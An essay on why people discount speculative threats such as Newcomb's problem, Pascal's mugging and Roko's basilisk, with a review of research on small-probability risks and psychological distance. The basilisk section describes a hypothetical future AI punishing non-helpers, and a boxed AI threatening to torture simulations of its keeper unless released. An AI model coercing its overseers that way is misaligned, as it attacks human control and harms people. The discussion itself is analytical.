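# Why People Discount Remote, Speculative Scenarios About Being Predicted and Manipulated

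## What are these scenarios, and what counts as discounting them?

Decision theory, the study of how to choose well when the outcome is uncertain, includes a few stories in which an agent anticipates how a person will reason and uses this to reward, threaten or steer them. The best known are Newcomb's problem (1960), Pascal's mugging (2007) and Roko's basilisk (2010). Newcomb's problem is a harmless puzzle about money. The other two can involve a terrible threat, and most people who hear the threat dismiss it. They discount the scenario, meaning they give it less weight in thought or action than its stated stakes seem to call for, though it is an open question whether the stakes call for any weight at all.

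### Credence and expected value

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a coin game that costs $1 to play and pays $3 for heads and nothing for tails, so the player ends up either $2 ahead or $1 behind. If the player's credence in heads is 1/2, the expected value is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or 50 cents, and the game is worth playing. If the player suspects the coin is biased and has a credence of only 1/3 in heads, the expected value is zero.

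Under standard decision theory, people should choose the act with the highest expected value. Philosophers usually measure value in "utility", a number for how much the person values an outcome, rather than in dollars. This advice is hard to fault for everyday gambles, but it lets a big enough prize make up for any odds, and the threatening scenarios depend on this. For example, if a coin has a one-in-a-million chance of landing heads, a $1 bet on heads is worth making for a $3 million prize but not for a $3 one.

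### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle but never published it. Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. He asked readers to imagine a being that has often predicted their choices correctly, has never been wrong about them as far as they know, and has done equally well with other people in the situation they now face.

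In the usual version, there are two boxes. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The being has already forecast your choice and set up the boxes, which it will not touch again. It put the million in box B if it expected you to take only B, and left B empty if it expected you to take both.

| | It expected you to take only B | It expected you to take both |
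|---|---|---|
| You take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing rests on causal reasoning, which judges an act only by its effects. Your choice cannot change what is in box B, so in either column of the table, taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 richer than taking only box B.

The case for one-boxing rests on evidential reasoning, which also counts what an act indicates about facts already settled. Taking only B is excellent evidence that the million is there. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is more than 50.05 percent accurate.

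Arguments of the "whichever column you are in" kind can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Nozick's readers made a similar complaint about two-boxing. In Scientific American (1974), he reported that many of them had pointed out that the million is not probabilistically independent of the choice. Defenders of causal reasoning agree, but reply that this is the wrong kind of dependence, because studying helps to produce a pass, whereas leaving box A on the table does not put anything in box B. Nozick's column also imagines onlookers who can see into box B from the far side. Whatever they see there, they know that you would do better by $1,000 to take both.

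Neither camp has persuaded the other. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) quotes Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the answer perfectly clear, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is, and many think the other half silly. Newcomb himself would have taken one box, reasoning that there is no point in fighting a God-like being. Wolpert and Benford argue that the two camps are playing different games. One-boxers assume that the predictor determines how closely its forecast tracks your choice, while two-boxers assume that you can choose independently of the forecast. These assumptions cannot both hold, and the usual statement of the puzzle does not specify which one to drop.

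### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that a person who cannot tell whether God exists should bet that God does. Let *p* be your credence in God's existence. If God exists and you have bet on God, your reward is infinite, and every other outcome has a finite value. The expected value of betting on God is then ∞ × *p* plus a finite amount, which is infinite for any *p* above zero. The expected value of betting against God is finite, so betting on God is better however small *p* is, as long as it isn't zero. A famous objection is that the same reasoning supports betting on any number of incompatible gods, and Diderot remarked that an imam could use it just as well.

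*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) replaces the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager with finite ones. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside the universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for numbers that grow very fast with each added arrow. 3↑↑3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. The mugger's number, with one more arrow, is so large that multiplying it by any probability a person could write out leaves it, for practical purposes, unchanged. Yudkowsky's example of such a probability is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long, and then a 1.

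Yudkowsky was worried about a machine that assigns probabilities using a formal version of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis becomes less likely as the shortest computer program describing it gets longer. A few symbols can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. The many-gods objection doesn't carry over neatly. The infinite stakes attached to rival gods are all the same size and arguably cancel, but when the stakes are finite and this large, the slightest difference between two tiny probabilities would dominate the rest of the calculation.

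In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into a promise. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to give him ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses, putting the probability that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal replies that so large a repayment is much less likely than a small one. At this point his credence is falling as the promise grows, which protects him from being persuaded by a larger offer.

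He gets into trouble when the mugger claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Before hearing the offer, Pascal assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion that the man has such powers and will use them to honour any promise, however extravagant. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair bet. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected gain of nearly 100 happy days. Pascal admits he can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

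Bostrom's Pascal puts no ceiling on how good an outcome can be, and he rejects both risk aversion and any discount for delay. Without these unusual commitments, the mugger's argument may fail. The EA Forum's *Pascal’s mugging* notes that people sometimes apply the term to anything with very high stakes, when it also requires a very small probability. A one-in-fifty chance of disaster is too large to qualify, so someone who ignores it is not resisting a Pascal's mugging.

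### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence that Yudkowsky founded. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing it supposedly puts the hearer in danger.

Roko imagined a benevolent future superintelligent AI that pursues what humanity would want on ideal reflection. Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible. It could not go back in time to make its builders work faster, but it might adopt a policy of punishing people who knew about the risks of human extinction and did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. Anyone who foresaw this policy would have a strong motive to give. The AI would particularly target people who had thought about this argument, since they would be best placed to predict its behavior.

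LessWrong's account of the basilisk explains the mechanism with two characters: Alice, who lives now, and Bob, a program that will exist later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows this because she has read Bob's source code, and the knowledge seems to compel her to leave the money although Bob does not exist yet. If Bob is a causal reasoner, he will see no point in punishing a past decision, and Alice will know that from his code too. For the threat to work, Bob must treat his own decision as linked to Alice's accurate model of it, much as a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem treats taking one box as linked to the prediction. Philosophers and forum writers call this kind of threat acausal. The two sides never communicate, and the threat works only because the victim imagines the threatener and expects to be predicted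 by it.

Bob also has to predict how the people who imagine him will respond. Punishing them gains him nothing unless the prospect of punishment changes what they do, so he has a motive to punish only if he expects them to give in.

Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, points out that Roko argued nobody should build an AI of this kind, because it would torture people. Popular retellings often present his argument as a pitch for donations instead. Other users mostly rejected Roko's argument, chiefly because they doubted that the AI would bother to carry out the punishment.

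If a predictor works by running a detailed simulation of you, the simulated copy has your memories and faces what looks like your choice, so you might be the copy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses Newcomb's predictor in these terms in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, and finds it no more mysterious that your free will should influence the simulation than that it should influence your own brain. If you might be the copy, your choice may determine whether the predictor fills the box, which gives even a causal reasoner some reason to take only one box. One of Aaronson's readers objected that predicting a person might not require a complete emulation, which seems right, since people predict each other every day without one.

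The simulation variant makes a nastier threat, because it concerns whoever is hearing it now rather than some other being in the far future. A commenter on Bensinger's post describes an AI, locked in a box, that tells its keeper it will create billions of simulations of them and torture them all unless the keeper lets it out, and adds that the keeper may already be one of those simulations. This variant needs an extra premise, that what happens to a copy of you happens to you or could be happening to you. The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) rejects the claim that your clones would be you. The blogger doubts being the same person even as their own future self.

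### How the scenarios differ

| | Newcomb's problem | Pascal's mugging | Roko's basilisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | $1 million | A vast reward (Bostrom) or mass death (Yudkowsky) | Torture |
| When the agent exists | Before the choice | At the time of the choice | After the choice, if ever |
| Role of prediction | The agent fills a box according to its forecast | The mugger knows how the victim reasons | Agent and victim must each model the other |
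| Grounds for belief | A track record, by stipulation | The mugger's word | An argument |

In all three scenarios, the stakes are large and the agent has power over the person because it anticipates how that person will think. This is only loosely true of the mugger, who doesn't predict any particular choice. Bostrom's mugger starts with an ordinary hold-up and some plain business offers, and claims to have magic powers only after he recognises his victim as Pascal, who he has heard is a committed maximiser of expected utility.

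None of the scenarios comes with direct evidence from the real world, but this lack matters differently in each. Nozick told his readers to suppose that they had enormous confidence in the predictor, so objecting that no such being exists doesn't address the puzzle. The same objection to the mugger is the start of an answer. Newcomb's problem is therefore useful mainly for testing whether a prediction already made can give someone a reason to act, while the mugging and the basilisk also test how much to believe the scenario.

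The difference between a promise and a threat also matters. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) argues that a firm policy of refusing all blackmail works against a mugger who makes threats, but not against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a trade.

### Three kinds of discounting

People who discount such a scenario may think it unlikely, give it some credence but little weight in their decisions, or decline to think about it.

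Low credence is the most natural of these but, on its own, the least protective. Bostrom's Pascal assigns the mugger's promise an extremely small but nonzero probability and still hands over his wallet. Disbelief would protect him only if his credence fell as fast as the promised reward grew, or if it were exactly zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of Pascal's wager makes the same point about strict atheists. If they assign God's existence a probability of zero, the infinite reward drops out of the sum and the argument gives them no reason to wager.

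People can also discount a scenario by giving it little weight in action. They grant a slight chance that the mugger is telling the truth, but keep the five dollars. Yudkowsky reacted similarly. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, and wondered whether he was ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. Discounting in this way requires either a limit on how much an outcome can matter or a rule of choice other than plain maximisation of expected value. This is a real drawback, since the plain rule works so well for coin tosses.

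People can decline to think about a scenario without estimating its probability. Voltaire found Pascal's talk of gambling and winnings indecent and childish in so grave a matter, which was more a refusal to discuss bets than a reason to bet against God. Yudkowsky, who removed Roko's post about the basilisk from the forum, told users not to think about distant blackmailers in detail. He argued that only detailed thought could give a blackmailer a motive to follow through. Most people who never give the basilisk a second thought presumably ignore it because they have other things to do, not because of decision theory.

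These forms of discounting require different evidence, even though the person declines to pay in each case. A survey question about probabilities measures credence, while a choice between gambles measures credence and weight together. We learn little from either method about someone who stopped reading the scenario.

Discussions of the basilisk also often confuse what causes a dismissal with what would justify it. If a man waves the mugger away because he is late for a train, that explains his action but doesn't show that he was right, though he may well have been. Yudkowsky raises both questions within a few lines of his post. He asks whether he has an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments that anyone could make, which is a question about his psychology. He also says that if he could formalise whatever was telling him not to pay, he might have an answer, which would be a justification.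 Finding a bias behind a dismissal does not show that the dismissal was mistaken, and a good argument against paying that was published years later cannot be why people laughed when they first heard the story.

A few researchers have run versions of Newcomb's problem as experiments, but most of the evidence about why people discount these scenarios comes from research on ordinary risks, where people have some idea of what could go wrong and are often given a probability. Pascal's mugging and Roko's basilisk provide neither, so applying that research to them assumes that people treat them as they treat a flood or a lottery ticket. People might instead neglect an outlandish threat even more than a familiar one, or find it harder to put out of mind.

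## How do people respond to very small chances of large losses?

Studies of ordinary risks find both neglect and overreaction, often in the same experiment. Faced with a 1 percent chance of losing money, some people pay nothing for protection and others pay many times the expected loss. Prospect theory, the best-known theory of risky choice, mainly predicts overreaction, but Kahneman and Tversky warned that it becomes unreliable when the chances are very small.

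### The probability weighting function

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed, describes how people choose rather than how they ought to. According to the theory, people don't multiply the value of an outcome by its probability. They multiply it by a decision weight, which is the influence the probability has on their choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed this formula for the weight of a single possible gain or loss:

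w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here *p* is the probability and *g* sets how far the curve bends. If *g* is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated *g* at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For losses, the formula gives these weights:

| Probability of the loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
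| 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.0084 | 8.4 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000072 | 72 |

People are most sensitive to changes in probability near impossibility and near certainty, so the curve relating probabilities to the weight people give them bends. A rise from no chance to a 10 percent chance affects their choices more than a rise from 30 to 40 percent.

The estimates come from 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts on a computer. The median student treated a 1 percent chance of losing $400 as equivalent to losing $14 for certain, although the expected loss is only $4. When the chance of a loss was 10 percent or less, 80 percent of the choices were cautious, but three of the 25 students usually preferred to take the risk.

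The students received a flat $25, so none could lose money. Tversky and Kahneman argued from other experiments that real payments make little difference. Ars Technica's *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) describes a large replication of the original 1979 version of prospect theory. The replication reproduced the theory's main contrasts between gains and losses, though many of the effects were smaller.

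People can overweight small chances without being afraid. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) explains the weighting curve by how people represent probabilities. In such accounts, someone with only a rough sense of what "1 percent" means also relies on what they expect chances to be like, and so may treat it as larger than it is.

### What happens near zero

Taken literally, the formula implies that a mugger could easily exploit people, because the ratio in the last column of the table grows without limit as the probability shrinks. Under the theory, people feel a loss a million times larger as only about 190,000 times worse, but this isn't enough to cancel the overweighting. Together, the two estimates imply that a person would pay about $20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million, which is 20 times the expected loss. Bostrom's Pascal, who gave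 the mugger's promise a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, would give it a decision weight about 1.7 million times as large and would hand over his wallet even more readily.

Researchers have not measured how much weight people give to probabilities below 1 percent when making decisions, according to *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025). The smallest probability Tversky and Kahneman used was 1 percent, and they described their formula for these weights as a reasonably good approximation only between 5 and 95 percent. Another widely used formula gives similar weights in that range but very different ones outside it. At 5 percent, the two formulas give weights of 0.11 and 0.17. Extrapolating the second formula to one in a million gives a weight 2,000 times the probability, according to a calculation in the same paper.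 With the numbers that fit the most extreme participant in the original study, the extrapolated weight is 30,000 times the probability.

The formulas also conflict with how people buy insurance. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009), in *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, point out that a person who followed a standard weighting function would insure fully against any sufficiently unlikely loss, even at an unfair premium. If the weight is 72 times the probability, a premium of ten times the expected loss looks like a bargain. But people often decline such insurance, and al-Nowaihi and Dhami conclude that people overweight low probabilities but ignore extremely low ones.

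Tversky and Kahneman wrote that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether", and that the weighting function is not well behaved near its endpoints. Prospect theory therefore makes no firm prediction about how people will respond to a mugger. It permits both reactions without specifying who will have which, or at what probability one replaces the other.

### Is there a threshold?

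Insurance is probably the closest everyday parallel to paying off a mugger, although the threat doesn't usually come from the insurer. The buyer pays a small, certain sum to remove a small chance of a large loss.

*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) reports a series of laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. The studies were part of a larger project on natural hazards, whose staff had interviewed 2,000 homeowners in flood-prone areas, half of them insured.

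Researchers have discussed two explanations for why people may not protect themselves against unlikely large losses. One is that each additional dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, so a huge loss is not proportionally worse than a modest one. The other is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold. In Pascal's mugging, someone with a threshold will ignore the mugger however many lives he threatens, provided the probability stays below it, but someone who feels large losses less than proportionally may still give in if the mugger keeps raising the number.

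Later studies give little support for a simple threshold. Theil notes in *To Insure or not to Insure?* that subsequent studies found a weaker version of the original effect and offered no convincing explanation for it. In *Insurance decisions for low-probability losses*, Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009) report an experiment designed to remove possible confounds in the earlier ones. They found the opposite effect, with subjects buying more insurance against the less likely losses.

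In *Black Swan Protection*, Ozdemir and Morone (2012) looked directly for a threshold. Their 96 subjects in Jena, Germany, first earned between 200 and 500 units of experimental money, then faced a 1 percent or 0.5 percent chance of losing all or half of it. Half the subjects stated the most they would pay for insurance. The others decided whether to buy it at a price equal to the expected loss.

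Most people in the buyers' group bought the insurance. When everything was at stake, 79 percent bought it at a 1 percent chance of loss and 71 percent at a 0.5 percent chance. In the group that named its own price, the average bid was 136 units when everything was at stake at a 1 percent chance, although the expected loss was at most 5 units. Halving the probability lowered the average bid only to 131, while halving the loss lowered it to 106. Everyone in this group bid more than the expected loss, so nobody in it treated the risk as zero.

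The bidding procedure may have inflated these figures. The computer drew the price at random from anywhere between zero and the subject's entire earnings, so a subject who wanted to be fairly sure of getting the insurance had to bid high. Ozdemir and Morone also tried to measure thresholds by asking subjects for the lowest probability at which they would buy. The average answers were between 3.7 and 9 percent, well above the probabilities at which most of the buyers' group had just bought. Ozdemir and Morone judged these answers inadequate for interpretation, and the answers did not predict how much people would pay. The experiment provides decent evidence against a common threshold at around 1 percent, but it provides little evidence about one in a million, where a threshold is much more plausible.

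Ozdemir and Morone also found that the probability of a loss mattered more when people decided whether to buy insurance, and the size of the loss mattered more when they said how much they would pay. Yudkowsky's mugger sets the price himself and asks for a yes or no. If the result carries over, his victim will focus mainly on how unlikely the threat is, and the mugger might have more success asking how much the victim would pay to save all those people.

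People can also act as if they ignore risks below some threshold without distorting probabilities. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people who maximise expected utility may leave a rare risk uninsured because finding out its true probability takes time or effort. This fits the basilisk rather well, since working out whether the threat makes sense requires a fair amount of decision theory.

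### Two peaks

An average can hide opposite reactions. Suppose the expected loss is 40 cents, and half the subjects bid nothing for insurance while the other half bid 80 cents. The average bid equals the expected loss, even though no subject bid 40 cents.

In the first experiment in *Insurance for low-probability hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), subjects bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1 to 90 percent. Average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability except 1 percent, where bids fell into two clusters, one at zero and the other far above the expected loss of 4 cents.

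In a second experiment, McClelland and colleagues kept the probability at 1 percent and raised the loss to $40. The two clusters appeared again and lasted through 50 rounds, which suggests that the small stakes in the first experiment, a 4-cent risk, don't fully explain the pattern. Subjects may have had little chance to learn from experience, because an event with a 1 percent chance in each round has about a 60 percent chance of never happening in 50 independent rounds. A subject who bid nothing could easily have finished the experiment thinking that was the right choice.

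The shape of prospect theory's curves can produce extreme decisions by itself. In *Prospect Theory and Insurance Behavior*, Kunreuther, Sanderson and Vetschera (1982) showed that someone who follows the theory should choose one of two extremes for any given risk, one of which is full insurance cover. But this result concerns how much cover a single person should buy, and doesn't explain why two people who face the same 1 percent chance react in opposite ways.

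### Worry and strong emotion

Worry seems to separate the people who pay nothing for insurance from those who pay too much. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) describes an insurance experiment with large monetary stakes and very small probabilities of loss. Some participants received exact probabilities and others received ambiguous ones. In both groups, many would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, worry affected how much people would pay far more than their own probability estimates did. Raising an ambiguous probability by a factor of 1,000 had almost no effect on the amount.

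An earlier paper, *Low-probability insurance decisions* (Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas, 2002), found that whether participants paid nothing or far too much for insurance depended on how concerned they were and was unrelated to their probability judgments. It is therefore hard to argue that the people who pay simply believe the danger is more likely.

Worry depends partly on belief, though. Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2002), in *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, asked experts and non-experts how much they wanted action on various risks. Worry explained most of the differences between people, but it depended largely on how probable they thought the risks were, and experts gave lower probabilities. So people may not worry about a frightening scenario if they think it is improbable.

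The results on ambiguity make it harder to explain why most people dismiss the basilisk. In the 2012 experiment, fewer people paid nothing when the probability was ambiguous, and those who did pay offered more. The basilisk's probability is extremely ambiguous, so it should alarm more people than an exactly stated risk would. The most likely reason it doesn't is that most people who hear about it presumably doubt the loss could happen, while participants in an insurance experiment have every reason to think it could. Such an experiment therefore can't measure the effect of that doubt.

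A related claim is that people become less sensitive to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked 40 participants to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite movie star. When both prizes were certain, 35 percent chose the kiss, but 70 percent chose it when each prize had only a 1 percent chance. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that lowering the probability of an emotionally rich outcome reduces its appeal much less than it does for cash. If the same is true of terror, making a vivid threat of torture improbable should weaken its effect only slightly.

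The kiss experiment failed to replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated it with 7,218 participants. The kiss was chosen by 51 percent when it was certain and 47 percent when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this as the only attempt to repeat the 2001 study. *Many Labs 2* did not repeat the work on electric shocks, which are closer to what the basilisk threatens than a pleasant outcome like a kiss. Still, the kiss experiment no longer supports the general claim, and the insurance results on worry are a better reason to take that claim seriously.

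The usual term for this insensitivity, "probability neglect", can be confusing because it is used for two nearly opposite responses. It often means that a frightened person ignores how small the chance is and overreacts, but Robinson and Botzen (2019), in *Determinants of Probability Neglect and Risk Attitudes for Disaster Risk*, use it for homeowners who treat a small chance of a flood as zero. Robinson and Botzen tested whether emotions and a "threshold of concern" explain how much homeowners would pay for flood insurance, and wrote that little was known about why people value protection against disasters either very highly or hardly at all.

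### Noticing a risk without noticing its size

People can know that a tiny risk exists and still have no sense of how small it is. Perfors and Van Dam (2018) tested this in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, using probabilities as low as 1 in 10,000. They had found no earlier laboratory task that went much below 1 in 200.

Their first experiment had 519 American participants, who started with between 3,000 and 7,000 points and chose between two options. The riskier one offered larger gains and a very small chance of losing every point. In one version, the safer option carried no risk, and people slightly preferred it. In the other, the safer option had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything, compared with 15 in 10,000 for the riskier option, and people strongly preferred the riskier one.

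Participants seem to have sorted the options into "risky" and "not risky", and once both were risky, they chose the larger gains. If they had rounded the small probabilities down to zero, they would have had no reason to prefer the safe option in the first version. They also don't seem to have weighed the probabilities properly, because the added risk of 1 in 10,000 would then hardly have mattered in the second.

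Participants also chose a policy for 2,000 rounds of the same game. Over that many rounds, the riskier option has about a 95 percent chance of wiping out a player's points at least once, compared with 18 percent for the safer one. When both options carried a risk, a small majority of the participants who stuck to one option throughout still chose the riskier one. The stakes were modest, since 1,000 points were worth 10 cents, and people might be more careful with their life savings. However, the number of points participants had to lose made no detectable difference to their choices.

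This result is evidence against the idea that people dismiss the mugger because they grasp how improbable his threat is. If people can't tell 1 in 10,000 from a probability fifteen times as large, they are unlikely to have a considered response to one in 10 quadrillion. Perhaps they never classify the mugger's threat as "risky". If they did, further reductions in its probability might do little to reassure them.

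### Described and experienced risks

In most of these experiments, participants read the probability as a number. In life, people often learn about a risk by living with it, and they respond differently. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) reviews a large body of research on this difference. People tend to overweight rare events when they read about them. *The description-experience gap* (Viúdez, Keating and Arantes, 2021) explains that this tendency reverses when people have to learn the probabilities from experience.

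Luck in sampling explains part of the gap. Someone who tries a gamble ten times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing a 1-in-100 event. Perfors and Van Dam give the example that motorcycling kills around 1 in 10,000 riders. Most people will never know anyone who died that way, so their experience suggests a probability of zero, while the few who do know a victim will probably overestimate the danger. Perfors and Van Dam also mention memory, estimation errors and the sensible use of limited mental resources as possible causes.

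Nobody has experienced punishment by a basilisk, so people know it only by description. The descriptions in these experiments usually include a probability, which the basilisk lacks, so the overweighting found there may not extend to it. People do have experience relevant to the mugger. They have met strangers who wanted money and made extravagant promises that came to nothing. This experience should lead them to underweight any rare case in which such a stranger is telling the truth.

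Memory can influence people even when they know the exact probability. In *Exaggerated Risk*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2009) presented the same odds as either a plain gamble or an insurance decision. One choice was between a 1 percent chance of losing £400 and a sure loss of £20. In the insurance version, the £400 was the value of the participant's luggage and the £20 was the premium. In the first of five experiments, the 60 students were more cautious about the luggage. When the probability of loss was high, they made the cautious choice 60 percent of the time in the insurance version, compared with 17 percent in the gambling version.

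Kusev and colleagues traced the difference to how easily people could recall similar events. Lost luggage is easier to recall than an abstract loss of £400. Nobody can recall a victim of the basilisk, so we would expect people to give it less weight. However, many people can recall a film in which a machine turns on its makers, and these experiments don't show whether remembering a film has the same effect as remembering a real event.

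## Do people discount an outcome because it is distant or hypothetical?

A common explanation is that people ignore remote scenarios because these feel too far away to matter. If Roko's basilisk ever exists, it will be in some future decade, and nobody has met anything like it. Psychologists use the term psychological distance for how remote something feels in time, space, social relation or likelihood.

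People may dismiss a distant outcome because they care less about it the longer they have to wait for it. Waiting clearly matters, but it can account for only a small part of the dismissal. Another possible explanation is that people think about distant things in vaguer terms, and vague thoughts don't frighten them much. That idea did badly in a very large experiment in 2026.

### Delay discounting

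Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 next year. Psychologists call this delay discounting and often describe it with a hyperbolic formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

In the formula V = A / (1 + kD), V is what an outcome is worth to a person now, A is the size of the outcome, D is the delay, and k measures how impatient the person is. Someone with a k of 0.1 per year would value $1,000 due in 30 years at 1,000 / (1 + 0.1 × 30), or $250.

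Most of the drop comes early. For this person, the first ten years of waiting take $500 off the value, and the next twenty take off only another $250. If the value instead fell by the same percentage every year, starting with the same first-year drop, the $1,000 would be worth only $57 after 30 years. Hyperbolic discounters therefore discount the far future, where the basilisk scenario is set, less than their impatience about the near future would suggest.

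The formula also predicts procrastination. Under Roko's argument, people should give money now to avoid a punishment much later. A hyperbolic discounter is most reluctant to pay when the payment is due today, but would readily promise to start paying in ten years. Such a person might sincerely resolve to donate and never do it, and an observer would find it hard to tell whether they had dismissed the argument or were just procrastinating.

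Delay cannot explain much more than that. In this example, a 30-year wait makes a punishment count for a quarter as much. If the torture would be a million times as bad as donating, it is still 250,000 times as bad after discounting. The wait would have to be about ten million years to make the two equal. Some scenarios also involve almost no wait. Bostrom's mugger promises to pay tomorrow, and in the simulation variant of the basilisk, the threat applies to whoever is hearing it now. People presumably don't find these versions any more persuasive.

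### Construal-level theory

In their construal-level theory, the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman propose that people think more abstractly about whatever is further away in time or space, less like themselves, or less likely to happen. A year before a wedding, a guest may think about love and well-dressed people. The day before, the same guest is thinking about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

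The theory also holds that abstract thinking affects what people predict, value and do. This could explain why people dismiss the basilisk. They may consider the general idea of an AI that punishes people without picturing anything happening to themselves. Pascal's mugging is harder to explain this way because the mugger is standing in front of his victim and wants an answer immediately. Only the improbability of his story could make it feel distant, so the theory's claim about likelihood matters most in this case.

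The evidence for the theory is weaker than it once looked. Psychologists published hundreds of experiments on it, and Soderberg and colleagues concluded in a 2015 meta-analysis that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction. But many of the experiments were small, and when Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024 with a correction for publication bias, the estimated effect was close to zero.

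### The multi-lab test

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of all four kinds of distance, involving 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. Each participant took part in one of four experiments and received either a close or a distant version of a scenario.

Participants then chose between two descriptions of each everyday action. For "locking a door", the concrete description was "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one was "securing the house". People who chose the abstract description more often were supposedly thinking more abstractly. Psychologists use this questionnaire more than any other measure of abstraction.

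The results below are values of *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. A positive value means distance made people choose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | Close version | Distant version | Original *d* | New *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the actions tomorrow | Doing them next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
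| Space | A new home just outside your city | A new home near a faraway city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | A person much like you | A person unlike you | No suitable study | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | A friend has a 95% chance of moving and needing your help | The chance is 5% | No suitable study | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

Only the result for time supports the theory, and the effect is tiny. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. An experiment would need almost 5,000 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small, and the original study had 32.

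Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted. This was caused by a flaw in the questionnaire, whose abstract descriptions tend to be more flattering than its concrete ones. The concrete description of "resisting temptation", for instance, is "saying no", and the abstract one is "showing moral courage". Participants apparently chose the more flattering descriptions for people like themselves, which made it look as if they thought about those people more abstractly. The effect vanished (*d* = 0.006) when Calderon and colleagues controlled for how positive each description was.

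### The reply and the audit

Defenders of the theory raise several objections in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argue that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the study's language, and that some translations lost the original meaning. They also describe the scenarios as confusing, weak or mixed up with positive and negative feelings. Their reanalysis of some of the data and their new experiment both show an effect of distance in time.

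The complaint about inattention has some basis, since 17 percent of participants could not correctly answer a question about the scenario they had just imagined. But excluding them made little difference. The estimate for time stayed at 0.08, although its interval now just included zero. If bad translations were responsible, we would expect the effects to vary by country or language, but Calderon and colleagues found no sign that they did.

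It is hard to say whether the scenarios were too weak. Participants rated the distant versions as more distant than the close ones, by about one standard deviation for time and two for likelihood. But Calderon and colleagues had each participant rate a scenario from an experiment they had not taken part in, so that the ratings would not depend on their memory of their own scenario. The defenders object that this did not check the actual manipulations.

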